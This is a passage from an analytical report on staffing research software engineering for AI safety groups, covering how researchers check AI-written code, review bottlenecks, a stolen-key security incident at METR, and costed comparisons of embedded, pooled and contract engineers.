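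Maintenance also depends on someone committing to it. Li and colleagues warned that easy rewrites could divide users among many similar tools that nobody had checked thoroughly. The rustar-aligner team gave its program to a consortium so that support would not depend on one contributor. An agent can repair a program when somebody asks, but other laboratories also need to know who will be responsible for requesting repairs in three years.

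It is unclear whether agents' code is harder to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents' code can affect later maintenance, and recommended testing more than whether an agent completes the immediate task. He et al. cite a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage when other developers later changed code written with AI.

### How researchers check AI-written code

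*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examines what scientists do when they have no professional to check their code. It analyses 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent programming task, how they used AI for it and how they decided the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, and about two in five were student research assistants.

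| Check mentioned | Share of the 506 usable accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a graph | 16.2% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

Running the code can be enough to check it when the task is to thicken the lines on a graph. But it is poor evidence that a program has merged two datasets correctly, because a wrong merge can run without an error. A scaffold in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also ran despite leaking test data to an agent.

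Respondents who reported more checks, or different ones, were not reliably more confident in their assessment. Confidence was more closely related to trust in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. Those with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves. More experienced programmers trusted themselves more but reported much the same checks, so experience alone may not lead to formal testing. However, the sample included only about ten research software engineers, too few to show whether they check code differently.

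The accounts probably understate how much people checked, because respondents may not have mentioned everything they did. Most respondents were using chatbots, whereas today's agents can run code and write tests without help, so the 2.8 percent figure should rise quickly. But if an agent misunderstands a task, its test can contain the same mistake as its code, and the code will pass. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between one person and one AI tool from checks that bring in independent evidence, such as a hand calculation or a colleague's review. A safety group without an engineer can still require one independent check before it publishes a result.

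### More code than people can review

Commercial software developers have more experience working with agents on a large scale. He et al. followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked the developers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed.

They reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting it with the change among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use, though other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. Engineers at different levels of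 seniority gained about equally. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer code but by only 12 percent in code from before 2022, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Most safety groups have fairly new code, so they may gain more than an old university project would.

Human reviewers could not keep up when the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a review with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

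That is reassuring for the company, but less so for research. Customers complain when a commercial product stops working, but an evaluation with a scoring error may still produce a believable number. He and colleagues also warned that reversals miss many kinds of defect. They studied a company that was unusually favourable to AI, and treated its gains as an upper bound.

A small lab could run into the same problem. Suppose five researchers each make four changes to the code a week, and the one experienced programmer spends 20 minutes reviewing each change. The reviews take nearly seven hours a week, or more than 13 if agents double the number of changes. AI can help with the reviews, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that this solves the problem. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI reviewers because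 they already had too many changes to review.

Writing more code does not necessarily produce much more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Using every generation of tool up to autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of releases by 30 percent. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

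Demirer and colleagues explained the difference by the human work that comes after coding, such as review and release. They estimated how easily AI output can replace this work and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives code (C) and human work (H) equal weight, with both starting at 1:

Output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 percent. The exponents follow from the elasticity, but the equal weights are only for illustration.

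Better agents could take over more of the later work, which would weaken the model's limit on output. Releases are also an imperfect measure of research, because a script used once to answer one question can still be valuable. A safety group may gain more from using agents for quick experiments than for building tools for others. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommended companies use smaller teams with more people on the later stages. A safety group that followed this advice would look for someone good at testing and maintaining software, even if they wrote code slowly.

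### The stolen key at METR

A security incident at METR shows what can go wrong when a researcher can build and publish software alone. METR (2026) reported that, in March, one of its researchers was running AI agents through an AI-written application on a personal cloud machine. The researcher had deliberately put the application on the public internet behind a login page, but a fault silently turned off the login protection for several days. The machine held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. An attacker stole the key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 in credits, roughly 15 times the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's computing bill. An AI company had given METR the credits, so METR did not lose that amount in cash (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

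METR gave several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff often run large evaluations and were used to heavy traffic and misleading error messages. When a company was rejecting excess requests, METR's internal dashboard did not show every user. The credits were free, so METR had no bill to alert it, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR already had technical staff, a platform team and serious security controls, so employing engineers was not enough to prevent the theft. The researcher was working outside the systems its engineers had built, and METR had no formal security review for applications that researchers put online.

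An engineer with the authority to review those applications might well have prevented it. Before coding agents, a researcher who wanted a public web application would more often have needed help from a colleague, who might have asked where the key was. A researcher with an agent does not have to wait for help, but may also miss that conversation. METR's earlier engineering did limit the damage. The researcher had no access to confidential models or data, so the stolen key did not give access to them.

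In a second incident, in May, the viewer for AI agents' run records on METR's public website had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The database also mistakenly contained some confidential model output. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. METR did not blame AI-written code this time, and an organisation with experienced engineers can evidently make such mistakes without it.

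METR responded by clarifying its ban on keeping company keys or data on outside machines, introducing a security review for public applications, and adding spending alerts where it could. It also hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer, and bought more help from an outside consultant. A smaller group could copy the rules and alerts for very little money, but someone would have to enforce the rules and respond to the alerts.

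### Which tasks still need a person

The studies and METR's experience suggest a rough division of engineering work. The grouping is an inference, and tasks will move between rows as agents improve.

| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Agents now do | Short scripts and graphs; first drafts of tests and documentation; speeding up code whose output must stay the same |
| Agents make cheaper | Moving software to a new language or library; building an evaluation to a clear plan; finding faults; reviewing changes |
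| Someone must still answer for | What counts as a correct result; who holds keys and how much they can spend; what goes on the public internet; upkeep that other groups depend on |

The person responsible for a task doesn't have to be an engineer. A research scientist is usually the best judge of whether an evaluation measures the right thing. Whoever controls keys and public applications needs some knowledge of security and enough authority to tell a principal investigator to wait. The maintainer needs a contract that will last as long as other people use the software. A group can divide these duties among its researchers, but it should write down who has each one and reduce their other work to make time for it.

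Research software engineers are also trying to put some of their expertise into the agents. The University of Washington's software centre built an AI platform and plugins that give coding agents instructions based on the engineers' working practices. The centre's paper, *LLMoxie* (2026), cites a study of more than 1,500 research software projects, of which only 17 percent combined heavy AI use with mature engineering. In Britain, the Institute for Research Software's *Good practice in research software development in the age of AI* was a series of courses in November and December 2026 for everyone from beginners to experienced developers.

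Plugins and courses let a few engineers help many more researchers than they could work with directly. Both would probably be most useful for the routine checks that O'Brien and colleagues' respondents seldom mentioned. A plugin can remind a researcher to write a test or keep a key out of an application, but the researcher can ignore the reminder, and the rest of the group may not know.

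## Which staffing arrangement fits which kind of safety group

A small group may have nobody to take on the duties that coding agents don't cover. Researchers and funders in AI safety have tried several times to supply engineers from outside. These attempts produced few measured results, but they show what terms the field has considered and how long the arrangements lasted.

### Proposals for shared safety engineers

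The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a nonprofit that supports researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. In a grant proposal, BERI (2017) asked for $241,400 to provide the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety lab at the University of California, Berkeley, with contractors for a year and a half. The first contractor it listed was a machine-learning engineer who would reproduce published results, turn theoretical algorithms into working code and prepare the lab's software for release. BERI argued that such tasks do little for a young academic's career but can impress an employer in industry. It planned to try people out for about two months before giving them larger projects, which is harder for a university to do.

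Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* lists a grant of $250,000 in January 2019 to hire engineers for CHAI. Open Philanthropy had recommended it after professors and students suggested the lab could make more progress with more engineering support. Another Open Philanthropy grant, of $705,000, supported CHAI for two years but funded the machine-learning researchers hired through BERI for only one. BERI also advertised for a full-time engineer to build a library of safe machine-learning methods with a lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Funding for that job was also certain for only a year, which BERI thought would be enough to write the core of the library.

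The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), started by four safety researchers in 2022, was the closest match to a research software group. Its founders described BERI as offering "operations as a service" and FAR as offering "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired people whom its partners had asked for, whereas FAR would recruit, train and manage its own engineers. Contracts ran for 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 for a full year. FAR's general funding covered the cost at first. FAR planned to charge heavy users at cost later, and they would pay from existing grants or from money FAR helped them raise. If too many researchers wanted help, FAR would choose the research it considered most promising.

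*On-demand Software Engineering Support for Academic AI Safety Labs* independently proposed the same idea: a nonprofit that would vet engineers, pay them industry salaries and lend them free to academic labs as contractors, code reviewers and mentors. A note added later refers readers to FAR. The hoped-for funder was the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, so a service funded this way would have needed a new funder almost immediately.

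FAR moved away from being mainly a service. At first it supported its four founders' own research and was trying out collaborations with two professors' labs. An Open Philanthropy grant of $425,800 then paid for one of the founders, Ethan Perez, to hire and supervise four engineers, which is closer to an embedded team than to a pool. By December 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the organisation had five technical staff and did most of its research in-house. It wanted to help with more outside research, but its staff had limited time. This shift was likely for a free service run by people with their own research plans, because outside requests brought in no money to hire more engineers.

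BERI survived by concentrating on administration. In 2026 it was supporting more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries and said the growing demand was for operational support. In an earlier survey of people it had helped, 28 of 58 replied. They estimated that 35 percent of the projects would not have happened without BERI and that another 54 percent would have taken longer or used more of their own time. These figures are weak evidence about engineers, because they cover all of BERI's help and come from people who benefited from it and are not neutral.

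The most recent offer came from a funder, Schmidt Sciences, whose 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offered grantees software engineering support through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, along with computing and credits for using commercial models. Grants ranged from under $1 million to more than $5 million over one to three years. Safety researchers could therefore ask for engineers from an existing pool without creating one.

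### What each arrangement needs

The comparison below is an inference from the older fields and from these proposals.

| Arrangement | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded engineer | A full post's worth of work in one group, several years' money and someone who can judge candidates | The engineer leaves, or nobody reviews their code |
| Shared pool | Several groups with uneven needs, a manager and an employer that pays salaries between projects | All the groups need help at once |
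| Required service work | Something valuable that members can't get elsewhere | Members leave or do the minimum |
| Permanent platform | A large volume of similar work and long-term funding | The work changes and the platform no longer fits it |
| Contract engineering | A clear specification, ready cash and someone to take over the result | The research question changes halfway through |

The University of Melbourne's *Research Software Engineering* reports that research staff find it difficult to be confident they are hiring the right engineers. It proposes a central office that would help with recruitment and technical advice while the engineers stay in their research teams. This arrangement would suit a principal investigator who has enough work for an engineer but has never interviewed one.

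Some AI institutes already have a small platform. Kempner Institute's *Org Chart 2.3.25* (2025) lists two senior research software engineers, a GPU specialist and a research computing engineer, alongside about 70 graduate fellows. AE Studio, which develops software for corporate clients, is closer to contract engineering. Outside researchers supply the idea, and its 25-person alignment team carries it out.

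### A worked example of pooling

A small calculation shows how much a pool might save. Suppose five safety groups each need 0.4 of a full-time engineer on average, and that need varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a measure of how far months typically fall from the average). Each group wants enough help for a month one standard deviation busier than average. If needs follow a bell curve, that is enough for about five months in six.

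A group on its own has to plan for 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 FTE. Five groups that hire separately will employ five engineers, one each.

A pool has to cover the five groups' combined demand, which averages 2.0 FTE. If the groups' busy months are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.3 × √5, or 0.67. The pool then needs 2.67 FTE, or three engineers. But if all five groups are busiest at the same time, for example after a major model release, the standard deviation is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, and the pool needs 3.5 FTE, or four engineers.

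So the pool saves two engineers at best and one at worst. The saving of one engineer comes from filling whole posts with several groups' work, and does not depend on when the busy months fall. The other depends on timing. For needs with a correlation of ρ between every pair of groups, the requirement is

2.0 + 0.3 × √(5 + 20ρ)

This passes three engineers when ρ reaches about 0.31, so even a moderate tendency to be busy together is enough to require the fourth.

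The calculation also assumes that engineers spend all their time on the groups' projects, which no one running a real pool expects. At 85 percent, the share in Cosden's group at Princeton, the groups would get less engineering time than calculated.

| Arrangement | FTE to cover | Engineers at 100% of time | Engineers at 85% of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group hires alone | 0.7 per group | 5 | 5 |
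| Pool, independent needs | 2.67 | 3 | 4 |
| Pool, needs peak together | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |

In the worst case the saving disappears, although four engineers would fall short by only 0.1 FTE. Some pools leave even less time for research projects. According to the Tübingen AI Center's *Software Engineering*, its engineers spend roughly 50 to 70 percent of their time on them. Three such engineers would provide 1.5 to 2.1 FTE, which at best barely covers the average need. A group with its own full-time engineer would also wait for help much less often than one that shares.

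Better coding agents may strengthen the case for sharing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer one matched the others' final result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. If all the engineering in the example went 1.8 times as fast, each group would need only 0.22 FTE on average. Five groups hiring alone would still employ five people, who would be idle most of the time, while a shared pool could manage with two engineers if the groups' needs were independent. The pilot study covered only one task, though, and groups might well use the time they saved to run more experiments.

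### How AI safety differs from the older fields

Universities have always paid programmers less than industry does, but AI companies have widened the gap. Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Few engineers will get such an offer, but the ordinary pay gap is enough to make hiring difficult. In *Hiring Programmers in Academia*, jefftk (2022) describes a conversation with a professor who was trying to hire a programmer. The university would pay at most about $100,000 for a full-time programmer, when a senior engineer at Google earned about $350,000. A grant large enough to pay more did not help, because the personnel department set the salary.

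The same university might have allowed the equivalent of $180,000 to $270,000 for a six-month term or an independent contractor, without benefits, so its rules pushed the professor towards short contracts. An outside nonprofit can offer both a higher salary and a longer contract, which is the best reason for a safety lab to use one. This was only one professor's experience, though. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) has since offered more for a research post at CHAI, with a range of $124,200 to $156,000, but for one year at first.

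Confidential access to models makes it harder for groups to share engineers. A company that lets one group test an unreleased model may not want the test logs seen by an engineer who spends two days a week with another group. If one of the five groups in the pooling example has such access and needs its own engineer, the other four still need 1.6 + 0.3 × √4 = 2.2 FTE, or three engineers, so the total rises from three to four. Genome centres and particle physics experiments also had data to protect, but their engineers usually worked for the organisation that held it.

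Evaluations also go out of date much faster than particle detectors. Engineers' skills remain useful after a particular evaluation is obsolete, so it makes sense for a funder to commit money to people for longer than to any particular tool. A permanent platform is safest for functions that change slowly, such as storing logs or running untrusted code.

Few organisations could require service work as CMS does, because there is no central laboratory that every safety researcher has to use. An organisation that offers a free computing cluster could ask for service work in return, though it would have less leverage than CMS. If 30 researchers used the cluster and each did one day of service work a month, they would provide about 1.5 FTE. That could cover testing and documentation, but with the work spread over so many people, perhaps none of them would know the code well enough to repair it.

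Funding is plentiful, but too few people are available to assess proposals, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), written by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The organisation expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026 and was advising dozens of other donors. Even successful organisations could wait for a renewal because nobody had time to look at it. A research group may survive a delay of several months, but an engineer whose contract is about to end will probably take another job.

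Commenters disputed how serious this shortage was. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why grantmakers could not simply fund them. If he was right, a funder could pay for engineers at established groups without much new investigation. Starting a shared pool of engineers takes more work, because someone has to find a founder and persuade several groups to join.

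### The case against separate engineers

A safety group that copies the old division between scientist and technician too closely can lose what researchers learn from building their own experiments. Someone who has written a scoring function knows which answers it is likely to misjudge, and may notice a strange result that an engineer would treat as a fault to fix. Handing over the code could also slow down a project whose design changes daily.

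That is a good reason for researchers to write the code for a particular experiment themselves, but much of the other work teaches little about AI safety. BERI's 2017 list, for example, included resolving conflicts between software packages. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate, had looked after CHAI's website and told BERI that handing it to a professional left her more attention for AI safety. Engineers can also teach, and researchers often told Cosden that engineers had mentored students and postdocs who were new to programming. A student who gives the job to a coding agent instead may miss the same lesson and have no colleague to explain what went wrong.

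Coding agents may make an experienced engineer more useful as a teacher. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. According to the interviews, senior engineers could spot and correct an agent's bad designs, whereas junior engineers often accepted the code and later had to rewrite it. These impressions are some evidence against filling an engineering post with the cheapest available graduate, although agents have improved since.

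The other serious objection is that people who keep research running can end up with less credit and worse prospects than the people they help, as Boyle's assistants did and as physicists who do "service work" can. A pool could make this worse if researchers treat it as a help desk. An engineer who spends two years on other people's urgent requests may end up without the papers and personal recommendations that the field hires on.

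Safety groups can separate research from engineering without giving engineers lower status. MATS Research found that leading AI companies separate safety research from the work of putting safety methods into their products, and want experienced engineers for the product work. Those engineers have high pay and their own route to promotion, which most university programmers lack. Nonprofits can also avoid a sharp division between the jobs, as FAR.AI and METR do by giving researchers and engineers one title and letting their roles overlap.

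Rules about credit probably matter more than titles. Princeton recommends making an engineer a co-author if the paper would not have been possible without them, and encourages everyone to discuss authorship as early as possible. A safety group could adopt that rule at no cost. It would help less with crediting engineers who maintain tools, because their work may support 20 papers without being essential to any one of them. An employer therefore also has to promote engineers for maintenance.

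Having no separate engineers makes the most sense for a very small group of good programmers who run short experiments on public models. It makes less sense once several people depend on the same code, because the researcher who wrote it has to choose between helping them and finishing a paper.

### A university lab of six

A university lab with a principal investigator, two postdocs and three doctoral students might need 0.4 FTE of engineering time on average. A full-time engineer would be idle more than half the time, unless the lab is building software for many outside users. The lab does better to buy two days a week from its university's pool of engineers. At the illustrative rate of £545 a day used earlier, 88 days a year would cost about £48,000. The lab should ask for the same engineer for at least a year or two, as Princeton's partners do.

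Many universities have no pool, or have one whose engineers know little about language models. Long-term posts are rare in other subjects too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, published an argument that few institutions have any way to create them. A lab without a suitable pool could ask a nonprofit such as BERI to employ an engineer on its behalf, perhaps shared with a neighbouring lab. The lab should begin with a trial of about two months.

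Before the lab hires contractors to turn a finished method into a public benchmark, the principal investigator should decide which lab member will maintain the benchmark and for how long. Required service work makes little sense in a group of six, because the members can agree on who looks after what.

### A nonprofit of fifteen

An organisation of fifteen needs about one full-time engineer, if its needs grow in proportion to its size. It sets its own salaries, so university pay rules do not apply. An embedded engineer is the natural choice, especially if AI companies give the group confidential access, because the engineer can work under the same agreements as everyone else.

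The first hire should probably be senior. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they wanted engineers who could turn vague requirements into working systems and help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. In a group this small, the same person would probably handle security, which also calls for seniority.

A single engineer is also a single point of failure, so one researcher could spend half a day a week (only 0.1 FTE) reviewing the engineer's changes and learning to run the systems. The reviews would also give the engineer a second opinion. Contractors can help with a large new evaluation, but the permanent engineer should write the specification and accept the finished work. A platform team of several people would be premature unless the nonprofit runs the same tests for many outside users.

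### A cluster with one main funder

A shared pool works best for a cluster of small groups that work on related problems and get most of their money from one source. For example, a dozen engineers at Cambridge's Institute of Computing for Climate Science serve climate teams with the same funder. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Better Code for Better Climate Science*, when one team needed to run a machine-learning model inside a climate model, the engineers solved the problem, noticed that other teams had it too, and turned their solution into a free tool called FTorch. Germany's national climate computing centre has since adopted it. The account comes from the funder, but adoption by outsiders is a fairly good sign that the tool is useful.

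Safety groups may share problems, such as running agents in secure containers or comparing results across model versions. Engineers who work with all the groups are more likely to notice when a problem is shared than researchers who each see one project.

A large funder should be able to afford four engineers. At METR's minimum salary of $285,548, their base pay would total about $1.14 million a year, roughly 0.1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI work in 2026. Finding someone to lead them may be harder, since the organisations MATS Research interviewed were short of senior people who could supervise others. With a good leader, five principal investigators would at least not each have to manage an engineer in a field they may not know.

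Depending on one funder creates problems that the pooling calculation omits. If the funder withdraws, the groups and their engineers lose their income at the same time. Groups may also hesitate to show unfinished work to engineers who report to the people deciding on the groups' next grants. An independent nonprofit or a university should therefore employ the engineers, with a commitment of at least three years and a reserve to cover the end of their contracts. The funder can pay for the basic service and let groups buy extra engineering time with their own grants.

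The cluster can employ fewer people than its busiest month requires. Three engineers who spend 85 percent of their time on projects provide 2.55 FTE, slightly less than the 2.67 FTE needed when the groups' busy months are independent. If all five groups need help at once, the shortfall is 0.95 FTE, or about one contractor for a few months. Hiring a contractor at peak times would usually be cheaper than adding a fourth or fifth permanent post. But a major model release would lead other safety groups to seek the same contractors, so the cluster would have to reserve their time in advance.
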